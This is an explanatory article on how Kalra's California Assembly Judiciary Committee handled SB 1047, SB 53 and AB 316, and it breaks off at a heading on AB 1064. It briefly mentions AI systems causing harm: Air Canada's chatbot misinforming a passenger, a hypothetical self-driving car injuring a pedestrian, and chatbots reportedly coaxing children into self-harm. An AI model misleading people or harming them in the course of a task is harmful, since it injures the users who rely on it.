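# Ash Kalra's California Assembly Judiciary Committee and its hearings on AI bills

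## What does the Assembly Judiciary Committee do, and why do AI bills go to it?

The Assembly Committee on Judiciary (the Judiciary Committee) is a standing committee of the California State Assembly, the 80-member lower house of the state legislature. Its twelve members examine bills before the full Assembly votes on them. The committee's home page, *Welcome to the Committee on Judiciary*, lists its main subjects as family law, product liability, tort liability (the duty to pay for harm done to others), the Civil Code (which holds many of the state's rules on contracts and personal rights), and the Evidence Code. Artificial intelligence is not listed, but AI bills come to the committee because they would affect what happens in court, by letting someone sue, setting a penalty, giving a company a defence, or changing what a contract can do.

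Ash Kalra, a Democrat from San José, became chair in November 2023. Under Kalra the committee heard both of State Senator Scott Wiener's bills on the safety of the most capable AI models, SB 1047 in July 2024 and SB 53 in July 2025. ("SB" marks a bill that began in the Senate, "AB" one that began in the Assembly.)

### From referral to the governor

Every bill has an author, the legislator who introduces it and argues for it at each stage. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, the Rules Committee of the author's house sends the bill to a policy committee based on its subject. If it chooses more than one committee, the author has to win a vote in each. Under the joint rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 1* (2025), a bill that would cost the state substantial money must also go to the fiscal committee, Appropriations.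 An AI bill can meet that test if it gives a state agency a lot of new work. The bill then goes to the floor, where most bills need 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the 40-member Senate.

The sequence then repeats in the other house. If the second house changes the bill, the first has to agree to the changes. If it doesn't, three members from each house try to settle the differences. So any change the Judiciary Committee makes to a Senate bill still needs the Senate's consent. The governor normally has 12 days to sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. The Legislature can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote in each house.

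Legislative deadlines cause Senate bills to reach the committee in a bunch. In 2025 each house had until 6 June to pass its own bills, and policy committees had until 18 July to deal with bills from the other house. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for 2 July 2024 lists 18 bills for discussion, with SB 1047 tenth, between a bill on internet-connected devices and one on grocery and pharmacy closures. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2025) for 1 July 2025 lists SB 53 among 19 measures, including three on the use of algorithms to set prices or rents and others on oil spills and on reparations for the descendants of enslaved people.

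### Why Judiciary as well as Privacy

Most AI bills in the Assembly go to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (the Privacy Committee), which handles the technology and the requirements for companies. The Judiciary Committee handles the consequences when a company doesn't meet those requirements. A bill that regulates AI usually covers both the requirements and the consequences.

The index to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *2023–2024 Bill Summary* shows where staff thought the AI bills belonged. They filed SB 1047 under "Damages and Civil Penalties", along with SB 942 on AI transparency, AB 2930 on automated decision tools and AB 3211 on tracing the origin of digital content. Under "Immunity and Scope of Liability" they put AB 1836, on digital replicas (highly realistic computer-generated versions of a real person's voice or likeness), and AB 3050, titled "Artificial intelligence".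 They listed AB 2811, on lawyers' use of AI in court filings, with the bills on attorneys. Other bills listed near the AI bills cover subjects such as diet pills, cannabis and avocado oil, but share the same kind of legal remedy.

Subject matter does not determine every referral, though. AB 2602, a 2024 law on performers' digital replicas that Kalra wrote, sets rules for contracts but went through other Assembly committees.

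These bills often use three enforcement terms, which are easiest to tell apart with an example. Suppose a law requires companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, and one company does not.

- If the statute contains a *private right of action*, a customer whom the company harmed can sue it directly, usually for money.
- Under *Attorney General enforcement*, only the state's chief lawyer can sue. The customer can complain to that office and hope it takes the case.
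- A *civil penalty* is money that a court orders the company to pay to the state, say $5,000 for each violation, without any criminal conviction. It does not compensate the customer.

A bill can let the Attorney General seek civil penalties and also let harmed people sue. Its author might give up the private suits to win over opponents.

Lawsuits over disabled access to shops and restaurants show why people disagree about letting individuals sue to enforce a law. *Most California senators supported this ADA lawsuit bill. It died anyway* (Kate Wolffe, CalMatters, 2026) describes a dispute over suits under the Americans with Disabilities Act. One man had filed thousands of them against small businesses in Northern California. Business groups complained that a small group of attorneys seeks settlements over technical violations. Disability rights groups answered that if businesses may wait for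 a complaint before fixing anything, fewer will comply in advance, and disabled people will find it harder to hold them accountable. Both arguments apply to any law that individuals can enforce in court. Private suits can go ahead even when a public office lacks the staff or interest to act, but they also reward people who go looking for violations.

### Before the hearing

The committee exerts much of its influence before anyone testifies. Under its rules for 2025–26, staff "may" set a bill for hearing if the author asks. The author first fills in a worksheet that explains the problem, the evidence for it, and who supports and opposes the bill. Letters from supporters and opponents are due seven days before the hearing. The author's substantive amendments are due eleven days before it, unless the chair relaxes that deadline.

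Committee lawyers then write the committee analysis, a staff report that explains the bill, lists its supporters and opponents, and sets out any amendments the committee proposes. The bill's author and the committee members get it first. The public generally gets it one working day before the hearing (Monday for a Tuesday hearing), which leaves outside groups little time to react to a new amendment.

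By that point, the bill's author and the committee have often already negotiated over the text in private. The author can accept committee amendments at or before the hearing, and refusing them can hurt the bill's chances. The clearest example is SB 84, a disability access bill by Senator Roger Niello, a Republican, which would have given small businesses 120 days to fix violations before anyone could sue. The Senate passed it by a wide margin, but Kalra never scheduled it. He told Wolffe this was because Niello had not agreed to amendments the committee had suggested outside the public process. Kalra said a bill that undermined the disabilities act, with no amendments taken, was "a slap in the face to the disability rights community". Niello said the committee wanted SB 84 turned into a copy of a rival Assembly bill it had just helped to shape. He had asked Kalra to let both bills go forward.

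A lobbyist whose client supported SB 84 told Wolffe that a chair rarely stops a bill from the other house this way. But the possibility affects any negotiation, because an author who rejects the committee's amendments cannot count on getting a vote.

### The hearing, step by step

Seven of the committee's twelve members make a quorum. If fewer are present, the chair can start the meeting as a subcommittee, which can take testimony but cannot pass a bill. Kalra started this way on 19 March 2024, as the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) shows.

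The author presents the bill. Two main witnesses then speak in support and two against, for about two minutes each. Everyone else gives only a name, an organisation and a position. A bill on which dozens of companies and advocacy groups have views therefore gets about eight minutes of prepared testimony, and the detailed arguments have to go into the letters and the analysis. Members then question the author and the witnesses, with no such fixed time limit, and tend to use this part to explain a doubt or a condition for their support.

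A member next makes a motion, often that the bill "do pass as amended" and go on to the next committee. The secretary calls the roll. Passing a bill takes a majority of the whole committee, seven votes, however many members are in the room. A member who is absent or declines to vote therefore does a bill as much harm as one who votes no. (Adopting committee amendments is easier, since a majority of those present and voting is enough.)

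Members come and go during a hearing, often because they have bills of their own in other rooms. Suppose six members vote aye, one short of the seven needed, and two vote no while four are away. Before the chair announces the result, the rules let the author or any member ask for the bill to be "placed on call", which holds the roll open. When the chair lifts the call later in the day, the missing members can add their votes, and those who have already voted can change theirs. If two of the four vote aye, the bill passes 8–2. The official tally can therefore differ from the one at the end of the debate, but all votes must be in before the committee adjourns.

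If the motion fails, the committee can grant one reconsideration. If it succeeds, the bill moves on, but an author who later makes significant changes has to tell the committee, which may get the bill back. Staff may put bills without written opposition on a consent calendar, and members pass them in one vote without testimony unless somebody objects.

### Kalra and the members

Kalra has a law degree from Georgetown University and worked for 11 years as a deputy public defender in Santa Clara County. Voters first elected him to the Assembly in 2016, making him the first Indian American in the California Legislature. His district includes most of San José. According to the California Courts profile *Ash Kalra*, he authored the California Racial Justice Act of 2020, which addresses racial discrimination in criminal convictions and sentencing, and since February 2025 he has been a voting member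 of the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts.

Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, appointed Kalra chair of the Judiciary Committee on 21 November 2023. Kalra's office announced the appointment the next day in *Assemblymember Kalra Named Chair of Judiciary Committee* (2023). He had sat on the committee for seven years and had chaired the Labor and Employment Committee for five. Rivas kept him as chair for the following session, as announced in *Speaker Robert Rivas Announces New Assembly Committee Chair Appointments* (2024).

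The committee's home page named Kalra as chair in July 2026, but it is unclear whether Kalra formally still holds the post in December. The 2025–26 session closed on 30 November, and the new Legislature does not meet to organise until 7 December. Last time, Speaker Rivas announced the chairs on 27 December. Rivas was still Speaker on 23 November 2026, when the Speaker's office published *Speaker Rivas Expands First-in-Nation Outcomes Review Oversight Program, Releases Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). The Daily Journal reported in *New Assembly Judiciary chair commits to funding courts* (2023) that Kalra hoped to lead the committee for several years and could stay in the Assembly until 2028 at the latest.

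The committee had twelve members at both of the July hearings, and five of the seats changed hands in between.

| Members in both years | 2024 only | 2025 only |
|---|---|---|
| Ash Kalra (chair), Diane Dixon (vice chair), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Isaac Bryan, Damon Connolly, Blanca Pacheco, Kate Sanchez | Matt Haney, Brian Maienschein, Tina McKinnor, Joe Patterson, Eloise Gómez Reyes | John Harabedian, Alexandra Macedo, Diane Papan, Catherine Stefani, Rick Chavez Zbur |

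Nine of the twelve members were Democrats each time, so they could pass a bill without any Republican votes, even if two Democrats didn't vote for it.

In both years, Bauer-Kahan chaired the Privacy Committee while sitting on Judiciary. Bauer-Kahan also wrote AI bills, including AB 2930 and AB 1836, and so could write an AI bill, chair the first committee to hear it and vote on it in the second. The rules bar members from voting where they have a personal interest, but writing a bill does not count as one. Members who have bills before their own committee present them after the other authors.

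### How often the committee stops a bill

Very few bills lose a vote in the Judiciary Committee. Its summary of the 2023–24 session covers 513 bills and resolutions:

| Outcome | From the Assembly | From the Senate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted or adopted | 169 | 117 | 286 |
| Vetoed | 21 | 16 | 37 |
| Voted down in the committee | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Died in the committee without such a vote | 34 | 4 | 38 |
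| Failed or died elsewhere | 129 | 21 | 150 |
| Assigned to the committee | 354 | 159 | 513 |

(The summary prints 30 as the total that died in the committee. That looks like a misprint, since 34 and 4 make 38, and only 38 brings the column to 513.)

The Senate column is the relevant one for SB 1047 and SB 53. Only five of the 159 measures that came over from the Senate, about 3%, died in the Judiciary Committee. Because nearly all Senate bills got out of the committee, a favourable vote alone is weak evidence of what it thought of a bill. Amendments are better evidence, but the totals don't include them.

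The figures also don't measure Kalra's record as chair. Kalra's name is on the cover of the summary, but the entire 2023 hearing season came before Kalra's appointment. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2023) shows Brian Maienschein, the chair at the time, presiding on 2 May 2023. Of the hearings counted, Kalra chaired only those in 2024, and the committee did not break its totals down by year.

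## What happened when the committee heard SB 1047 in July 2024?

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and to reduce any serious risk they found. The Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9–1 on 2 July 2024, after Scott Wiener, its author, agreed to change the sections on enforcement and whistleblowers. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

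### The bill that reached the committee

The Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing on 18 June, describes the bill just before it went to Judiciary. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. Staff estimated that 10²⁶ operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any then existing model.

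Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol listing the tests it planned to run. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and put safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such a harm remained. Each year a senior officer had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying.

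Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. The civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the model shut down or deleted, but only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

On 18 June, two weeks before the July hearing, Wiener accepted a long list of amendments from the Privacy Committee, according to CalMatters' transcript of that committee's hearing. The amendments removed an exemption that let developers certify their own models as harmless, required outside audits from 2028, and limited the shutdown duty to copies of a model that the developer controlled. Wiener also promised to work with the Judiciary Committee to revise enforcement and expand whistleblower protections. So the two committees had already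 divided the work by July, and Judiciary's share was fairly narrow.

### What Wiener agreed to change

Judiciary staff finished one version of their analysis on 29 June and another on 1 July, the day before the hearing. They thought the bill was needed. *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* (Gillmore, 2024) quotes their view that the unpredictability of advanced models "underscores the necessity for stringent oversight and safety protocols". The staff also worried that malicious users could use these tools for more sophisticated attacks.

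Wiener opened by accepting the amendments in the analysis. According to CalMatters' transcript, they covered whistleblower protections, a restructured enforcement section, and technical and clarifying changes that followed from the Privacy Committee's work.

The Judiciary amendments almost certainly extended the bill's whistleblower rules to contractors. In June the bill barred a developer from silencing or punishing an employee who told the Attorney General that the developer was breaking the new law. By mid-August the rules also applied to contractors. According to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a contractor working on a covered model had to have its own internal whistleblowing programme and tell its employees about their rights, until Wiener eased those duties. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so this is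 a supporter's account. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists only one new version of the bill between 20 June and 19 August, dated 3 July, the day after the Judiciary hearing.

The enforcement changes seem to have been more modest. Still, only the Attorney General could sue. Developers could still face penalties for violations that had harmed nobody, and courts could still order a shutdown or deletion. Wiener did not remove those two provisions until August. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the Chamber was still studying the liability amendments but expected its objections to persist.

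### Did the bill ask for a guarantee?

Wiener's two main witnesses were Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that works on AI policy. Hendrycks said technical research alone could not make AI safe and that the bill would give companies a strong incentive to put safety first. Gandhi argued that the bill would write into law what the industry already accepted as good practice. Almost every major AI company had made similar voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul a month earlier.

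Bennett, the first opposition witness, said the bill would make developers guarantee that they could prevent certain harms, whatever other people did with their models. She said this put "an untenable level of risk on developers". She compared the bill to a law that made the designer of a powerful engine certify that nobody could ever build a dangerous car around it, and held the designer liable for any crash.

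Wiener replied that the bill contained no such guarantee. He said a developer had to evaluate the model, say whether it had found a reasonable risk of a massive harm, and try to reduce that risk. He accepted the engine comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, because the law already expects manufacturers to design engines safely even though drivers may misuse them. As for prison, he said the perjury clause worked like the one on a driver's licence application and applied only to people who lied on purpose.

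The bill's text supports Wiener on the word "guarantee". The safety protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harms, which the bill said did not mean full or even practical certainty. But Bennett's worry had some basis, because a developer still had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable without any court decisions under the new law to guide it, and the Attorney General could later dispute that decision.

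### Existing law and the size of the penalties

Wiener answered concerns about liability mainly by pointing out that anyone harmed by an AI model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, and that the developer could contest the claim. He called SB 1047 "profoundly more narrow" because only the Attorney General could sue under it, and only when a developer had broken one of its rules.

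That comparison is accurate but incomplete, because the new liability would have added to existing liability. The Privacy Committee's analysis noted that the bill's duties were cumulative and left existing rights and remedies in place. Developers could still have been sued on the same grounds as before, and the state could also have sued them under the bill.

Joe Patterson, a Republican member, asked why the bill should add the Attorney General if people could already sue. Wiener said that tort law deals with harm after it happens, while the bill set out a specific duty to test beforehand, which might prevent both the harm and the lawsuit. This was a better argument than the one about narrowness because it gave a reason for having the law, rather than only a reason for developers not to mind it.

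Patterson liked the idea of testing but thought the penalties might be heavy-handed for something the state had not tried yet, and might drive investment away. He suggested starting with tests and reports. When Wiener described the bill as "light touch", Patterson said nobody on either side had described it to him that way.

Wiener answered that the Attorney General didn't have the staff to sue often. He said the office had brought only a few housing cases, all of them extreme. This may have reassured developers, but it also meant that most violations would probably go unpunished. Wiener had turned down requests to require developers to get a licence or to hold them liable for harm even when they had done nothing wrong. A company couldn't avoid the bill by moving to Miami, since it applied to anyone doing business in California.

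Wiener made the bill sound narrower than it was when he told Patterson that developers could be sued only if they had skipped their duties and a catastrophe had followed. Both the June text and the one he was about to amend allowed penalties without any harm. The bill came closer to his description only with the August amendments.

### Open-source models

Ion Stoica, a computer science professor at Berkeley and a co-founder of the data company Databricks, was the second opposition witness. Most of his testimony was about open-source models, which anyone can download, run and modify. He predicted that if the bill passed, Californian developers would stop releasing them, and within a year everyone would be using models from abroad, probably from China. Three of the six best open models already came from China, according to a ranking run by his own research group. He also expected researchers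 to leave for places with fewer restrictions.

Kalra asked Wiener what liability a developer would have after openly releasing a model. Wiener repeated that such a developer could already be sued. He added that, under the bill, developers did not have to be able to shut down copies they no longer possessed, and they stopped being responsible for a model once somebody else had fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) past a certain threshold.

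The threshold was 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the computing power that made a model "covered" in the first place. If other people retrained a model using less than that, the original developer was still responsible for the result. Privacy Committee staff doubted that any developer could keep a model safe through so much retraining, and wrote: "It is not clear that this is possible." They compared two rough figures. A leaked and possibly unreliable specification put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. OpenAI, meanwhile, reported that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens. A downloaded model could therefore become quite different long before its developer stopped being responsible for it. The June amendments let a new state office revise the threshold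 from 2027 but did not solve this problem.

Stoica also argued that safer cars and planes usually cost more to build, and that a law covering only models above a certain cost would push developers of open models to choose a cheaper, less capable model over one that was both powerful and safe. Wiener did not answer this objection.

### Were voluntary commitments enough?

Kalra's first question had also been to Wiener. He brought up Bennett's phrase about untenable risk and said he understood that many companies had already voluntarily committed to the same or stricter standards. Wiener agreed, and later said that Meta, which he believed was the largest developer of open models, had publicly made such a commitment. Meta nevertheless opposed the bill. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained in a letter to lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" (quoted in European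 Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

Damon Connolly, a Democrat, raised the same fact with the opponents and asked whether it wasn't worrying to rely on promises if the harms could be catastrophic. He also asked the two witnesses whether they had signed the commitments themselves, and neither answered.

Stoica said the risks and the tests were both still hypothetical, and noted that nobody had regulated cars in 1900. He wanted the state to fund research into how models work and publish good benchmarks, then let publicity and competition push companies to do well on them. If the tests proved sound and companies still refused to run them, he said, lawmakers could make them compulsory.

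Connolly asked, "Do we wait for a catastrophe before regulating for safety?" Wiener said a massive number of people had died by the time the government regulated cars in the 1960s. Hendrycks said voluntary promises were doubtful because companies had already changed their minds about safety. He said Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team and released the news on a Friday evening, Microsoft had done something similar, and safety staff had been leaving OpenAI.

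The two sides were closer here than their testimony suggests. Stoica was willing to make testing compulsory eventually, and Hendrycks wanted to regulate only the most severe risks. They disagreed about whether the tests were good enough yet and what might happen while everyone waited for better ones. Wiener's reliance on the voluntary commitments both supported and weakened the case for the bill. If companies were already doing the tests, the law would place little extra burden on them, but it would also change little unless some of them stopped.

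### Kalra's judgement and the vote

Kalra asked the opponents no questions, and both of the questions he did ask gave Wiener a chance to reply to the opponents' arguments. He also seconded the motion himself. Before the vote, he drily thanked Wiener for bringing the committee "these easy bills that have no complexity to them at all". He said he had read Wiener's six-page response to critics and found it thorough. He added that neither he, representing San José, nor Wiener, representing San Francisco, wanted to stifle innovation there, and that the bill "strikes the appropriate balance in that regard".

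The committee held the roll open for absent members, and the final result was 9–1, with two members absent. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) gives only these totals, but the nine ayes probably came from the committee's nine Democrats and the no from one of its three Republicans (Patterson, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez). FastDemocracy's list of the ayes shows that all nine Democrats, including Kalra, voted for the bill on the Assembly floor in August, and none of the three Republicans did. Patterson and Dixon also sat on the Privacy Committee, where neither had voted for or against the bill, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024).

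### What survived August

The bill went next to the Appropriations Committee, whose staff estimated that it could cost the state up to $10 million a year. The committee passed it 11–3 on 15 August with a large set of amendments from Wiener. The amendments removed much of the enforcement section but far less of the whistleblower protections. The final wording is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

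| Provision | June, before Judiciary | Final bill | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | No change |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | August |
| Orders to shut down or delete a model | Named as remedies | Not named | August |
| Yearly certification | Under penalty of perjury | A statement of compliance, with no perjury clause | August |
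| Who could not silence or punish workers | Developers | Developers, contractors and subcontractors | Almost certainly July |
| Whom workers could tell | Attorney General | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Probably July |

The final bill kept the July rules for contractors but made them less strict. According to Calvin, contractors no longer needed their own whistleblowing programmes, because their workers could use the developer's. Workers could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had broken no rule.

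Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. This partly addressed Bennett's complaint about guarantees, since courts have long decided what a reasonable person would have done. For open-source developers, he added a rule that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would not count as its developer. This protected people who adapt models, but the companies that release them were still responsible for versions below the threshold.

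The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, seven votes more than it needed. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day (LegiPlex, 2024).

At the July hearing, Patterson asked whether Newsom would support the bill, since the governor seemed to prefer a hands-off approach to AI. "I speak for Scott Wiener, not Gavin Newsom," Wiener said. He added that the Legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century.

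Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His first objection had some force, because although state officials could have revised the bill's computing threshold from 2027, only the Legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. A cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law until lawmakers acted. Stoica, the only person at the Judiciary hearing to attack the cost threshold, complained instead that it would discourage spending on safety.

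The Legislature did not override the veto. Newsom convened a group of experts to work out how California should regulate the most capable models, and Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year.

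## What did the committee do with SB 53 and the bills on liability for AI?

SB 53 was a small bill when the Judiciary Committee heard it on 1 July 2025. It protected employees of large AI developers who reported extreme dangers, and it set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. The committee passed it 12–0 without amending it. Wiener and other committees later added safety rules for companies and penalties for breaking them. The Judiciary Committee never examined those parts.

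### SB 53 as the committee saw it

Wiener told members that both parts came from SB 1047 and that neither had been "at the center of the controversy". According to CalMatters' transcript, he began by thanking the bill's sponsors for helping defeat a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The US Senate had just rejected it 99–1.

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, spoke about CalCompute. Olle said a few companies controlled most of the computing power needed for AI, and so had outsized influence over what got built. By Olle's figures, Stanford had 300 specialised AI chips and Microsoft had 1.8 million. New York already had a shared system, which more than 200 researchers were using for work such as climate models and cancer diagnosis.

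Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the youth-led group Encode, said that California already protected workers who reported a violation of the law. But few laws dealt with the dangers of advanced AI, so an employee who found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon might have no violation to report. SB 53's whistleblower section would protect the employee for reporting the danger itself, or for reporting that the company had made false statements about it. Calvin stressed that this protection would apply only to very large developers and extremely severe harms, and only if the employee went to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company.

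Kalra asked whether anyone wanted to speak against the bill, and nobody did. Diane Dixon, the Republican vice chair, said she liked it but had thought the whole bill would expire in 2027. Wiener explained that only the planning group for CalCompute would dissolve. When she asked what the whistleblower section was for, he said some AI labs took safety very seriously and others perhaps less so, and that only the people inside them knew which was which.

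SB 53's March text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), protected reports of "critical risks", with a threshold of 100 people killed or injured. The only criticism came from a supporter, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who asked, "Do you have to kill a hundred people?" She said the committee analysis had explained why the bill might need broader definitions.

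Kalra agreed that the whistleblower section could use "some fine tuning" and said he was sure that Bauer-Kahan and her Privacy Committee staff would keep working on it with Wiener. He also praised Wiener's "extraordinary work in this space" and said he hoped the governor would sign the bill "at some point". Alexandra Macedo, a Republican, seconded the motion, and all twelve members voted aye. The Judiciary Committee's own contribution was a recommendation, which it left to the Privacy Committee to act on. That was fairly safe, since Bauer-Kahan had just raised the problem herself.

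### How SB 53 grew

The Assembly had planned to send SB 53 to Privacy first and Judiciary second, but it reversed the order on 12 June, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). As a result, the Judiciary Committee finished with the bill a week before Wiener expanded it.

| Date in 2025 | Main change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Large developers must publish their safety protocols | Wiener's own amendments |
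| 16 July | Outside audits from 2030 and new enforcement rules | Privacy Committee |
| 2 September | Audits removed | After the Appropriations Committee's vote |
| 5 September | Safety and reporting rules rewritten | Assembly floor |

Newsom's group of experts had published its report in June, and Wiener had told the Judiciary Committee that he was discussing with Bauer-Kahan which of its recommendations to include in SB 53.

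Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that Bauer-Kahan told the Privacy Committee's July hearing that companies would define and publish their own safety protocols, and "then they will have to follow them". The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the resulting version, which required developers to publish a report with each new model and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents. Maximum penalties ranged from $10,000 to $10 million, depending on how much harm a violation risked and whether the developer knew about it. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight more staff, at about $2 million a year. TechNet (a technology trade group), Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce now opposed the bill.

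The September rewrite softened parts of the bill. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), developers no longer had to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". They had to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explained, among other things, how they accounted for national and international standards. Incident reports would go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the Attorney General would still enforce the law.

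These changes were substantial, so the Assembly sent the bill back to a committee under its Rule 77.2, as Bauer-Kahan explained in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). It went only to the Privacy Committee, which passed it 12–1 on 11 September. The Assembly then passed it 59–7, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29–8. No senator had voted against the bill in May, before it regulated companies' safety practices. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

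### What the Judiciary Committee had examined

The Assembly Judiciary Committee had examined CalCompute and an early form of the whistleblower protections in the law Newsom signed, but not the published frameworks, incident reports or civil penalties. It is odd that the committee didn't examine the penalties, since such provisions are the usual reason for sending it an AI bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee didn't review them either. Its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), covered the 27 March version, which dealt only with CalCompute and whistleblowers.

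The whistleblower section also changed after 1 July, but only partly in the direction Bauer-Kahan and Kalra had wanted. The enacted law lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50. But while the August version had protected contractors as well as employees, the September rewrite limited the new protections to "covered employees", meaning those whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovered a danger outside their job would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which requires a suspected violation.

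The transparency rules make that older law more useful than it was when Calvin testified. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the new duties are legally binding, so a company that fails to meet them is breaking the law, and an employee who reports it has protection. If a developer publishes a framework promising certain tests and then skips them, an employee who complains can now probably point to a violation, whereas in July 2025 there might have been none.

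SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires critical incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The CalCompute group's report is due by 1 January 2027, but that part of the law applies only if the Legislature funds it.

### AB 316: can a company blame its AI?

SB 53 sets rules for companies to follow before any harm occurs. In lawsuits over harm that has already occurred, AB 316, by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, a Democrat from the Sacramento area, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

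The Assembly Judiciary Committee was the first committee to hear the bill, and passed it 12–0 without amendments on 25 March 2025. Kalra and all three Republicans voted for it.

A person suing for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused their injury. If an independent event came between the failure and the injury, the defendant can argue that the event was the real cause. With this defence, a company might try to argue that its own AI's actions were such an event.

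Shiran Zohar, a lawyer on the Judiciary Committee's staff, gave a hypothetical example in an analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025). A company, XYZ, sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, it skips several recommended safety steps and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and badly injures a pedestrian.

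Under AB 316, XYZ cannot answer the pedestrian's lawsuit by saying that the software decided to accelerate on its own. It can still argue that:

- its testing was reasonable,
- the missing tests made no difference to the crash,
- nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the software did, or
- the carmaker shares the blame because it left out a manual override.

On Zohar's facts, XYZ would probably lose anyway, because it cut corners on testing and road closures are common. If it had tested carefully and the car had failed in some bizarre situation, it might win.

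TechNet objected that the bill risked making companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had not been careless. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also worried that a court might read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence that helped show what caused the harm. The second worry was reasonable, because the early text was little more than a definition and the ban. The Senate addressed it on 2 September with amendments that expressly preserve other defences, evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was at fault. The strict liability objection is harder to sustain against the final text, because the person suing still has to prove every part of their case.

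The bill bars defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because the AI did it, but they can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do. A good defence lawyer will try to turn the first argument into the second. Judges will have to distinguish the two, because Zohar's analysis doesn't fully settle the matter. It describes the bill as an attempt to shut out the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably, but also notes that evidence about foreseeability remains admissible.

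The law's practical effect is also uncertain. Zohar called it "largely preemptive", since no court had tested the defence. Companies sued over AI had instead relied on free speech, Section 230 (a federal law that limits online services' liability for content posted by others), or weaknesses in the evidence, and AB 316 leaves all of those arguments available. The Senate's staff did find one attempt to use the defence, in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

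The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the need for a law against even a weak argument, saying that waiting for the courts could take decades. It said the courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability rules as a corner shop.

Krell added the word "modified" in April, before the Privacy Committee's hearing, so that the ban also covers people who adapt someone else's AI. The committee passed the bill 11–2, and the Assembly approved the final version 78–0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Krell called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" and mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

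### AB 1064: lawsuits over children's chatbots

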